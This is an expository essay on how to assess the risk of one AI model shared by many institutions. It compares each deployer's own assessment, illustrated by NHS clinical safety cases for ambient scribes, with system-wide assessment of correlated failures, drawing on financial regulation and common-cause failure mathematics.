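# Assessing the Risks of One AI Model Used by Many Institutions: Deployer by Deployer or as a Whole

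## One model, many institutions and two ways to assess the risk

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, and other organisations can build it into their own products. Developing such a model costs so much that few companies do it, but many institutions use the models that result. A hospital, a local council and a bank may all depend on the same model without dealing with one another, and perhaps without knowing that they share it. Each can assess the risk of its own use, but people disagree about whether these separate assessments cover the overall risk of so many institutions depending on one model.

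Much of the vocabulary comes from European law. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. Often a software vendor between the two builds the model into a finished product. The Act calls such a vendor a "downstream provider".

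In an imaginary case, a hospital, a council and a bank all use the same AI model. The hospital uses it to draft letters to patients and their family doctors. The council uses it to sort benefit claims into those that staff can approve quickly and those that need a closer look. The bank uses it to screen payments for signs of fraud, which is an ordinary use. In the 2024 survey behind the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), 64% of financial firms were using AI for fraud detection or planning to.

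### From the base model to the front desk

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, outline four layers in a customer-service chatbot: one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a developer adds safety filters and specialist knowledge, and the user applies their own settings. When an institution uses a model for letters to patients, the deployer's configuration takes the place of the user's settings.

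The base model, which is the trained network, is at the bottom. All three institutions share it, so they also share every gap in its training data.

The next layer is the cloud service, which includes the machines that run the model and the interface through which other software sends it text and gets text back. Institutions that share this layer share its outages, capacity limits and security holes. Suppose one cloud company serves the hospital and the bank, and another serves the council. A breakdown at the first company would disrupt the hospital and stop the bank's payment screening, but would not affect the council.

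The vendor's product sits on top of that. The vendor of the hospital's letter-writing software wrote the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, chose the reference documents it can use and set the filters on its output. Every other hospital with the same software shares those choices. The council does not, because its claims software comes from a different vendor. The bank has no vendor because its engineers wrote their own application.

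The deployer also sets up some things for itself, such as the local letter templates, the score above which the bank holds a payment, or the rule that a doctor must sign each letter. Institutions have little or nothing in common in these arrangements.

So the hospital belongs to several groups at once. A bad update from the vendor would harm only hospitals, but a flaw in the base model would also harm a bank and a council that the hospital's managers have never had reason to think about.

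Neumann and Singh note that each party in the chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. In discussing the spread of vendors' models, the Bank of England mentions that about half the firms in the 2024 survey reported only a partial understanding of the AI they use. The layers also can't always be inspected separately. Neumann and Singh give the example of a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the result as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The employer then receives a formal report about an employee who may have been only briefly stressed. A test of any one component might have found nothing wrong. Open access to the model's internals would help only partly, since the software around it can stay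 closed.

### What each assessment is for

A deployment-level assessment covers what can go wrong in only one deployer's use of the model, how likely that is, and how bad it would be for the people affected. The deployer makes the assessment, using documents from the vendor and the provider, because it knows the workflow and holds most of the data. The hospital needs a sample of its own letters with the mistakes marked, a record of how often doctors correct the drafts, and some idea of how the work would continue without the model.

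A system-level assessment covers all the deployers that share a component. It examines how much harm would follow if the component failed or made errors for many of them at once, and whether the services around them could cope. No single deployer can determine this, so the assessment requires a body that can see across institutions, such as a central bank, a sector regulator or a national health authority. A provider might do part of it, but one that sells through vendors may not know which hospitals use its product. The assessor needs a register of which institutions use which component at each layer, outputs from several deployers on comparable cases, the dates of model updates, and an estimate of how long it would take to switch to an alternative.

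Both assessments can start from the EU AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, but they need different probabilities. The hospital estimates the chance that its own letters go wrong. An assessment of the whole needs the chance that the hospital, council and bank all go wrong in the same week, which nobody can calculate from the three separate figures without knowing how the failures are related.

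The Bank of England already does both kinds of work. Its *Response to TSC Inquiry Report on AI in Financial Services* (the TSC is Parliament's Treasury Committee) cites the principles the Bank issued in 2023 for how each bank should manage the risk of its own models. It also describes a separate programme on how AI affects the financial system as a whole. For this, the Bank plans to draw on the regular survey of firms, a consortium that discusses AI in finance, and reports from supervisors and market contacts. Audits of such wider effects are not common, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which warns that evaluations of individual systems might miss risks that emerge when AI interacts with existing social and economic structures.

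### Being hit together

There are three ways in which one cause can reach many deployers, and they leave different traces.

The plainest risk is that the service stops. If a data centre fails or ransomware locks a supplier's servers, every institution that relies on the model loses it in the same hour. The Bank of England is most concerned about cases where firms rely on a small number of providers and cannot move quickly to another. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues call this a lack of substitutability in a policy note drawn from a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors financial stability. They point out that the cost of building a large model keeps new suppliers out, and that switching may be expensive for a firm whose supplier gets into trouble. An outage is at least obvious, because hospital secretaries go back to typing, claims pile up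 at the council, and the bank has to choose between holding payments and letting them through unscreened.

Shared errors are harder to notice. Suppose the model handles double-barrelled surnames badly and sometimes treats one person as two. The hospital finds a few letters with the wrong name on them, the council finds some claims sorted wrongly, and the bank delays some honest payments. All three services keep running, and each institution's error rate may stay within what it tolerates, although the errors fall on the same people. The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "algorithmic monocultures" for the repeated use of one model in consequential decisions, and identifies correlated failures as the danger. The Bank of England gives an example from banking, in which a weakness in a widely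 used model leads many lenders to misjudge the same risks and so misprice credit. Changing vendor may not help. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record a workshop whose participants listed correlated errors separately from single points of failure and expected them wherever firms use the same or similar models, even from different vendors.

The last way is a change at the source. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lists the base model, the prompt templates, the definitions of the tools a model may call and the documents it looks up as shared dependencies, so a change to any of them spreads to every user. The change may be well meant, such as a provider's routine update, or hostile, such as an attacker planting false documents in a collection that many products consult. In both cases, earlier assessments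 no longer describe the system in use. The damage may look like an outage or a run of shared errors, but the version history shows when the change was made. The paper therefore recommends that firms keep these components in an inventory under version control and independent review.

Financial authorities also worry about a risk that requires firms to interact as well as share a component. If many traders' models recommend the same positions, the traders may all sell at once, each pushing down the price for the others. The hospital, the council and the bank can fail on the same day without interacting, because they use the same model.

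### Where the disagreement lies

People who put the setting first start from the premise, which few dispute, that safety depends on context. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on this, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but worse in the home of someone who needs care. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that a model's safety properties cannot be established apart from the prompts, retrieved documents, tools and staff routines around it, because these shape its behaviour so strongly. *The risk of an AI system does not depend only on the model*, a contribution to the European Commission's Futurium forum, describes the same model being used to summarise internal notes, rank job applicants and trigger financial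 transactions. The main risks of these uses are lost time, discrimination and financial loss, respectively.

Risk depends on the institution as well as the task. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) argues that much of the risk arises in the organisation that deploys the system, from its incentives, its staff's readiness and its oversight. He contrasts a multinational that has lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that runs an off-the-shelf tool and has little capacity to check it. On this view, we can't say how risky a model is without specifying who uses it and for what. Staff at the hospital and the council are the people who can tell that a doctor will read a bad draft letter before signing it, while a wrongly sorted claim can leave a family short of money for weeks.

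Few hold this view without qualification (the Futurium post grants that general-purpose models can carry risks of their own). The other side argues that some risk remains even after every deployer has assessed its own use well. The Bank of England says that, in finance generally, risks to the system can arise even where each firm manages its own risks properly, particularly when firms lack the information or the incentive to consider the system in their decisions. NIST likewise places some risks at the level of an "ecosystem", beyond any one organisation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, observes that standard evaluation tests whether a single deployment improves on a baseline, and calls for audits of correlation across the whole population of deployed models.

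In its file, the hospital plans to bring in temporary typists during an outage, which may be sound for one hospital. But if forty hospitals use the same product, all forty may have the same plan, and the local agencies do not have that many typists. A defender of local assessment can reasonably reply that a regulator could tell each hospital to assume its neighbours are short of staff too. That works for outages, but it is much less clear what a hospital should assume about surname errors in a bank's payment system, or how it would hear of them.

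The NSF workshop's list of what makes context matter includes scale, which complicates the division between the two approaches. A fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice does more harm than one bad driver. If "context" is understood broadly enough to include how many other institutions use the same model, the disagreement is partly about who could know that number.

Assessing the institutions as a group may not reveal any extra risk. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a single shared algorithm makes systemic rejection, in which every institution turns the same person down, more likely. The comparison with farming, where planting one crop raises the chance of losing the whole harvest, is not evidence about lending or hiring, and the paper warns against relying on it.

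### "Systemic risk" in finance and in the AI Act

Part of the confusion comes from the term "systemic risk". It has two official meanings, and neither is quite the risk of many deployers failing together, which is what the term seems to describe.

The financial concept of systemic risk is older. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces it through the banking literature of the 1980s and 1990s to the 2010 EU regulation that governs the European Systemic Risk Board. The regulation defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy. This definition starts with the system and whether it keeps working. Cecchetti and colleagues list five sources of systemic risk: mismatches between assets that are hard to sell and debts that fall due at once, common exposures, interconnectedness,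 lack of substitutes, and heavy borrowing. Common exposures are closely related to the shared error, and lack of substitutes to the outage.

The AI Act starts from the model instead. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the chain of products built on the model. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended other parts of Article 3 but not this definition. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Act applies the label "high-risk" to particular uses, such as employment or essential services, while "systemic risk" concerns what a model can do before anyone has deployed it. The code of practice that accompanies the Act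 lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation.

Hacker and colleagues think the Act's definition is too narrow. They argue that research on systemic risk in finance looks at how parts interact, and that a definition tied to the capabilities of single frontier models leaves out those interactions. A smaller model embedded deep in critical infrastructure could fall outside that definition. Their proposed scheme, which is not law, includes a category for the widespread adoption of one model, where hundreds of applications share a single point of failure.

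If the cloud company fails and the hospital and the bank lose the model for two days, the financial definition covers the event only if the trouble with payments threatens the financial system. The disruption to the hospital's letters is irrelevant. Whether the AI Act covers the event is less clear. An explanatory recital, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes, includes "disruptions of critical sectors" among its examples. But Hacker and colleagues think the Act most likely counts a risk only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater, and an outage has little to do with how advanced a model is. Mishandled surnames probably wouldn't count either, since older models can make the same mistake. A fault could therefore do real harm in all three institutions without being a systemic risk in either official sense.

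## Assessing a single deployment

English health care has a detailed written procedure for assessing a single deployment, which makes it a useful example of what a deployer can find out alone. One national standard, DCB0129, covers the company that makes health software, and another, DCB0160, covers the organisation that uses it. Both go back to 2009, and the current versions date from 2018, before hospitals had language models to assess.

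The example here is a general practice (a family doctors' clinic) that wants an AI tool to write its consultation notes. Tools like this, which the NHS calls ambient scribes, record the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribe it, and use a language model to summarise the transcript for the patient's record.

### Two safety cases for one product

The assessment starts with the manufacturer, which under DCB0129 looks for ways its product could harm patients, reduces those risks and writes up the result as a clinical safety case. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for release. The same case serves all the product's customers.

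The practice then needs its own safety case under DCB0160 and can't simply adopt a neighbouring surgery's. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, explain that each organisation must assess the product in the circumstances of its own deployment, from installation through updates until it stops using the product. One surgery may have noisier rooms and more temporary doctors than its neighbour, for example.

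A clinical safety officer leads this work. The officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. In a typical workshop, the officer and the staff go through the product's functions one at a time and ask what would happen to a patient if each went wrong. They enter the answers in a hazard log, which lists every hazard with its possible clinical effect, the controls against it and the remaining risk. The officer must approve the safety case report, which draws on the log. The log stays open afterwards because updates and incidents can change the assessment.

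Health bodies must for now only "have regard to" the two standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although NHS England's introductory page calls compliance mandatory. Parliament has strengthened the powers behind the standards. A change in force since July 2025 turned the duty into "must comply", and another, from February 2026, allows the duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards. The listing for DCB0160 in NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of the consultation on that revision.

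The practice also completes a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which covers the patient's information rather than the accuracy of the note. It sets out what the tool records, on what legal basis, where the recording goes and who can see it. The practice must establish who is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and who is a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that doctors don't need explicit consent to use a scribe, but must tell patients about it at the start and do without it if a patient objects. A large shared system may need several DPIAs in layers, as the NHS's Federated Data Platform does. The EU AI Act also requires some deployers to assess effects on people's rights more broadly.

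### One hazard from cause to residual risk

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing critical information among the clinical hazards of these tools. Suppose a patient mentions as she is leaving that penicillin once made her throat swell, but the summary omits this because the microphone caught only part of the sentence or the model classified it as small talk. Either failure is the cause, and the hazard is a record with a serious allergy missing. The harm comes months later, when another doctor reads the record, sees no allergy and prescribes penicillin.

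The officer now scores the hazard for likelihood and severity. The safety case for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard* has a typical pair of scales. Likelihood runs from "very low", a negligible possibility, to "very high", certain or almost certain. Severity depends on both the injury and how many people suffer it. One patient's death is "major", and several deaths are "catastrophic". A missed penicillin allergy can kill, so the practice scores it as major. Without controls, the practice rates the likelihood as medium, which the scale defines as "possible".

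The next step is to choose controls. In *Digital Clinical Safety and AVT*, Roche sorts them into changes to the software, training, and changes to how people work (AVT, or ambient voice technology, is another name for these tools). The practice could set up the note template so that a doctor cannot save it with the allergies field blank. It could train doctors to repeat any allergy aloud in case the microphone missed it the first time. It could also have them read the note through before the patient leaves the room.

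The severity stays at major because penicillin is still just as dangerous to this patient. The controls make the error less likely, and the practice might now score its likelihood as low, meaning that it could happen but won't on the great majority of occasions. The residual risk is major harm at low likelihood, and the doctors who run the practice as partners must decide whether to accept it.

The step from medium to low is the least reliable part of the assessment because it depends on busy people reading carefully. NHS England warns of overreliance on the tools. A doctor who has read forty correct notes in a row may skim the next one, and an omission is hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. The practice needs some data of its own, so it has to try the tool on real consultations.

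*System-level and pilot approach to clinical risk management for primary care*, from Wessex LMCs (local medical committees, which represent family doctors), argues that such software cannot be assessed properly without live use, but that live use without any assurance puts patients at risk and breaches DCB0160. It recommends a controlled pilot, before which the practice writes down what it wants to learn. NHS England allows pilots of up to four months but does not exempt them from the standards.

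In a pilot, the officer could compare a sample of notes with the recordings and count the missing allergies. The two assessments can conflict here. Under the April 2026 data guidance that Digital Health describes, organisations should normally delete recordings and transcripts once a clinician has checked the summary, but they may keep them for a clear reason, such as monitoring the tool's performance. The practice therefore has to plan for the sample in its DPIA, or it will delete the evidence it needs for its safety case.

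### The national registry

NHS England has tried to reduce the work of assessing a deployment. Its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* introduces a national registry of suppliers, available since January 2026, with a library of the documents each has submitted. To join, a supplier must show, among other things, that its product is registered as a medical device of at least Class 1 with the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator. It must also have completed the NHS's general assessment for digital products and be able to report how its tool performs.

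Suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that the paperwork is complete and does not endorse any of the products. The registry means a practice doesn't have to collect the documents itself, but someone at the practice still has to read them.

In its guidance, NHS England wants buyers to check independently of the supplier whether a tool is a medical device. A tool that summarises speech probably is one, while a tool that only transcribes it probably is not. NHS England also wants deployers to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, separately from the manufacturer's. These are sensible precautions, and they take time from people with the right skills.

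NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases during 2026 and 2027, which is late for organisations that its planning framework already directs to deploy the tools "at pace". Evidence on safety is thin. A study sponsored by NHS England found that doctors using scribes spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, in appointments that were 8.2% shorter. A practice can't use these figures to estimate how many allergies the scribes fail to record. In November 2026, Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* described the effects on cost and safety as "still not well understood".

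### The same model in different hospitals

Assessing each site separately takes a lot of paperwork, but the best-known evidence against relying on one good test for every site comes from an older kind of tool. Epic, an American company whose record system is used in many hospitals, supplied a model that scored inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The usual measure for such a model is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan figure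 was 0.63. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in a single American network and found that the model's performance varied among them too, which suggests that Michigan was not an isolated case. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses. Nine hospitals are too few to show which of these factors mattered most. Although the hospitals used the same product and belonged to the same organisation, one hospital's result would have misled another.

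These studies are old, and a sepsis score works quite differently from a language model that writes notes, but the reason for testing locally still applies. NHS England cautions that scribes may perform less well with some accents and regional dialects, with people who speak English as a second language, and with speech disorders. A practice in Newcastle and one in east London could therefore get different error rates from the same version of the same scribe. Neither could learn its own rate from the manufacturer's safety case, which is a strong argument for assessing each deployment in its own setting.

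The nine-hospital study also supports assessing the model as a whole. Each hospital could have measured how well the model worked on its own wards, but someone had to compare all nine sets of results to see that it struggled wherever patients were sicker.

### Too few people to do the work

A general practice may have only a few doctors. SSLMCs, a group of local medical committees, calls it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own safety officer. Training at practitioner level costs £475 and places are limited. The group recommends that practices ask their integrated care board, the regional NHS body that plans and funds services, to pay for a doctor to do the job for many practices. But it says many boards can't yet offer consistent help, and a practice without that help is still responsible.

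Hospitals have more staff and much more software. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, asking how many digital tools they used and how many had the two safety cases. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 gave counts of their tools, totalling 14,747 deployments. Where the replies covered safety cases, 17.3% of deployments had both and 70.1% had neither. In the median hospital trust, 24.5% of tools had both. The widely repeated finding that three in four digital tools in a typical trust do not demonstrate compliance comes from this figure.

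Missing proof of safety does not establish that three in four tools are dangerous. The organisations reported their own data and differed in what they counted, with one trust listing 1,115 tools and some only three. The survey counted each deployment separately, so a popular product without a safety case appears many times. It left out general practice, where one would expect worse results. It also accepted any safety case without checking its quality, although Oskrochi and colleagues know of cases that were little more than a template with the name changed.

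Much of the gap involves old systems. A council of NHS safety officers has argued that software that has run for years without trouble probably carries less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for years. They cite the heart-disease risk calculator QRISK2, which gave wrong scores in one supplier's software from 2009 to 2016, affecting at least 260,000 people. This is a good reply, because nobody at the practices had reason to report trouble while the scores looked plausible.

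More resources would fix much of this. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, an August 2026 press release about the same team's follow-up study, reports that hospital trusts had on average the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers. The earlier survey found an average of 107 tools per trust, so each full-time officer would have about eighty to look after. Even that understates the load, because most officers fit the work around another job. Some are medical directors or chief nurses, who have the authority to stop a bad purchase but little time to read hazard logs. The standards are demanding, but a well-organised deployer can meet them. Thirteen organisations reported both safety cases for every tool they used, and the largest of these had 50 tools.

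Sharing the work also helps. Cheung's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* describes how the care board in North East London supplies a DPIA for practices to agree to and collects their hazard logs in one repository. In the South West of England, groups of practices identify hazards together. A central team applies the controls it can and gives each practice a "local implementation document" to complete, listing the controls that only the practice can apply.

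It is a little unclear how much work this leaves for the practice. Roche tells practices that they "need do nothing further" where the central team finds the remaining risk acceptable. Wessex LMCs expect every practice to complete the document regardless, and insist that the practice still owns the risk. The Wessex position seems safer after the sepsis studies, because a central team can't know how well a scribe works for one surgery's patients.

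The South West programme uses what it calls a "system-level approach", which spares each practice from repeating the same analysis. It still assesses what could go wrong in a practice and does not estimate what would happen if all the practices had the same problem at once, so it is not a system-level assessment in the sense used here.

### What more staff would not reveal

If every practice in England had a full-time safety officer, many entries in the hazard logs would improve. The officers would know how often their scribe omits an allergy and whether their doctors read the notes. Some would have checked a few QRISK2 scores against another calculator and found the error years earlier.

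Such an officer still wouldn't know how far the error had spread. A practice that sees wrong scores on its own screens can't tell whether the cause is a local setting or a fault in every copy of the software, and it can't see what other practices have reported. NHS England advises practices to report incidents to the manufacturer, to the body that commissions their services and to a national database, because an incident often matters beyond one practice.

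Outages are even harder to assess. NHS England suggests that contracts promise a level of service, such as 99.9% availability, which permits nearly nine hours of failure a year. The officer can plan for those hours by having doctors type their notes as they used to. But if a plan needs outside help, such as the hospital's temporary typists, the availability of that help depends on who else has lost the service at the same time.

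The officer could ask the vendor, which may be willing to say which base model it uses, which cloud company hosts it and how many other practices are customers. But the vendor is unlikely to know who uses the same model through a different vendor, and a list of its customers would not show what they plan to do in an outage. These facts are spread across organisations that have no obligation to answer the practice, so adding a second officer would not help.

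The overlap can be large. Robinson (2026) reports in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* that NHS England's Midlands region has chosen Heidi as its sole supplier of note-writing tools. Heidi's scribe is also one of the two in the North East London pilot that Cheung describes. A practice in Birmingham and another in Hackney might therefore depend on the same product, and each could carry out its DCB0160 assessment faultlessly without learning that the other uses it.

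Even the severity scale reflects this. If a faulty update made the scribe drop allergies in both practices, and one patient died in each, each practice would log a major harm, but a single log covering both would record a catastrophic one.

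## Deciding which risks can be added up across deployers

If a national body collected every hospital's own assessment of the same AI product and added up the figures, the total would be right for some purposes, however closely the hospitals' failures are connected, but wrong by a factor of thousands for others. Basic probability theory is enough to distinguish these cases.

### Averages add up

Imagine 100 hospitals that depend on one AI product. Each has estimated that it has a 1% chance of a serious failure in the coming year. (All the figures for these hospitals are illustrative.)

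The expected number of failures, meaning the average over many such years, is 100 times 1%, or one, whether or not the hospitals' failures are connected. If the hospitals fail independently, most years have zero, one or two failures. If they can only fail together, one year in a hundred has 100 failures and the rest have none.

Expected harm adds up in the same way, provided that harm grows in proportion to the number of failures. If each failure creates 300 hours of retyping letters for a hospital, and one failure a year is expected across the group, the expected total is 300 hours a year. A health ministry budgeting for the typing could get this figure from the local assessments, without a system-level assessment.

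Local risk figures can be added up only if they are complete. A hospital might leave the cloud company out of its file because it has no control over it, and the total would then be too low. The harm at one hospital must also not depend on what is happening at the others, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Where both conditions hold, as they do for many everyday harms, it is reasonable to assess each use in its own setting.

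### The chance of a very bad year

To decide how many relief staff to keep ready, the ministry needs to know the chance that many hospitals fail in the same year. That chance depends heavily on how the failures are related, so the ministry can't work it out from the average alone.

The variance of the yearly count measures how far it tends to stray from the average. If n hospitals each fail with probability p, and r is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, the variance of the count is

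np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

When r is 0, one hospital's failure doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, they always fail together. The formula adds up each hospital's variance, p(1 − p), plus r times that amount for every pairing of two hospitals, counting each pair in both directions. A group of 100 has 9,900 such pairings, so even a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance.

Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes apply the same formula to bonds that may default in *Credit risk assessment of fixed income portfolios*. They compare two investments with expected losses of 0.51% and 0.59%. An investor who looked only at those figures would choose the first, although the standard deviation of its losses (the square root of the variance) is more than two and a half times that of the second. They also show that buying more bonds reduces risk only up to a point, because the part that comes from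 correlation remains.

If the 100 hospitals fail independently, the probability that ten or more fail in a given year is about 0.00000008, or once in 13 million years.

Now suppose a fifth of each hospital's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a faulty update from the provider. Reliability engineers calculate this with the beta-factor model, in which a fixed fraction of each component's failures (beta) comes from a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in the software company's manual, explains that under the model the whole group fails whenever the common cause occurs. In the example, the update has a 0.2% chance each year of going wrong and stopping all 100 hospitals, and each hospital also has a 0.8% chance of failing for its own reasons. The expected number of failures is still about one, but the probability of ten or more has risen to about 0.002, or once in 500 years,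 because that is how often the update goes wrong.

The nuclear industry led in developing such methods. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the industry's first guideline to 1975 and explain that common-cause failures matter because they can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing spares. For example, installing three pumps instead of one adds little safety if the same flood would stop all three.

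One fifth is an arbitrary share, and the true share could be higher. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (2026) cites an analysis of 39 IT outages that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals over twenty years. The analysis found that 44% of the outages hit several sites at once, though some of those sites may have belonged to the same hospital. However, assuming that the update stops every hospital is pessimistic, since some might install it late. Engineers have more elaborate models for causes that affect only part of a group.

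Having each hospital use a more cautious figure would not correct for shared causes. If every hospital doubled its estimate to 2%, the expected number of failures, which was already right, would double. The calculated chance of ten or more failures would rise only to about 0.00003, still some sixty times too low. According to Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes, the rating agency Standard & Poor's once did something similar by raising the default probability of the bonds in a portfolio and then treating them as independent. It later abandoned the method.

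### When the neighbours can't help

Harm often grows faster than the number of failures. If one hospital closes its emergency department, ambulances can go to the next one, but if that one has closed too, they have to go further or wait.

If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, two failures do four times as much harm as one, and a hundred do 10,000 times as much. Under this assumption, the expected harm each year is about twice that of a single failure if the hospitals fail independently, and about 21 times with the shared update. Nearly all of the harm with the shared update comes from the one year in 500 when every hospital fails, since 0.002 times 10,000 is 20. In both cases, each hospital's own risk is 1% and the expected number of failures is about one. So when harm grows faster than the number of failures, assessors cannot work out even the average harm from the local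 assessments.

The square is a convenient choice, and nobody has established the true curve. However, a real attack provides some evidence that trouble at one hospital makes care worse at others. In May 2021, ransomware disabled four hospitals in San Diego County that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two nearby emergency departments whose computers were still working. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, daily visits rose by 15% and ambulance arrivals by 35%. The number of patients who left without seeing a clinician more than doubled, from 158 to 360. The attack may not explain the whole increase, because this is a simple before-and-after comparison and visits were still almost 10% above their old level in the month after the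 hospitals recovered.

Survival may also fall at hospitals near one under attack. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (2026), a review, cites a study by Pham and colleagues of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. At the neighbouring hospitals, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Few such patients reach any one hospital in a month, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In both studies the neighbouring hospitals still had working systems. If they had depended on the same failed component, they could have helped much less.

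### Why separate systems fail on the same cases

If hospitals bought different products, a bad update would reach only some of them. That would help with outages, but even systems that share no components can have correlated errors, because some cases are harder than others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report on software for critical uses such as flight control, worked out how much this matters. For such software, engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, hoping the teams will make different mistakes.

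Different teams could write many programs to one specification. We can define an input's difficulty as the proportion of these possible programs that would give the wrong answer on it. The average difficulty is p, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input.

Now choose two programs. On an input with difficulty d, each fails with probability d, and since the teams worked separately, both fail with probability d². The overall chance of a joint failure is therefore the average of d² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so both programs fail with probability

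p² + the variance of difficulty.

If failures were independent, the probability of two failing together would be p². Eckhardt and Lee proved that this holds only if every input is equally difficult, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

The difference can be large. Suppose 2% of cases are hard, half of all possible systems fail on each hard case, and no system fails on the rest. Any one system then fails on 1% of cases on average. If failures were independent, two separately built systems would both fail on 0.01% of cases. In fact, they would both fail on an average of one in four hard cases, or 0.5% of all cases, which is fifty times higher. Two deployers using the same system would fail together on 1% of cases, so in this example a separately built second system only halves the joint failures.

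Low error rates do not remove the problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the aim is a voting system that fails less than once in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. If difficulty varies across inputs as much as Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable to expect, it takes seventeen. Adding programs makes the vote worse on inputs where more than half of all programs fail, because the wrong answers are in the majority. These results are averages over all the programs that teams might write, so a particular pair might never fail together.

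The variance formula for the hospitals follows from the same reasoning. Notes on credit risk from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) derive it by letting the default probability shared by all borrowers vary at random, just as difficulty varies between inputs. A year with a faulty update is in effect a difficult input that every hospital faces at once.

Even a single deployer can make this mistake in its own assessment. A doctors' practice might multiply the chance that its scribe omits an allergy by the chance that the doctor fails to notice, which assumes the two are independent. But an allergy that a patient mumbles on the way out is hard for the microphone to pick up and easy for the doctor to forget, so the chance of both happening is higher than the product.

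### Knight and Leveson's test

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

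Six of the students' 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would have been expected if the versions failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them. One fault arose when the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. It could do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The students also gave "surprisingly similar" answers to a questionnaire about the hardest parts of the task. These results fit Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which the difficulty comes from the case itself. However,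 the experiment did not measure how difficulty varied, so it could not test their formula directly.

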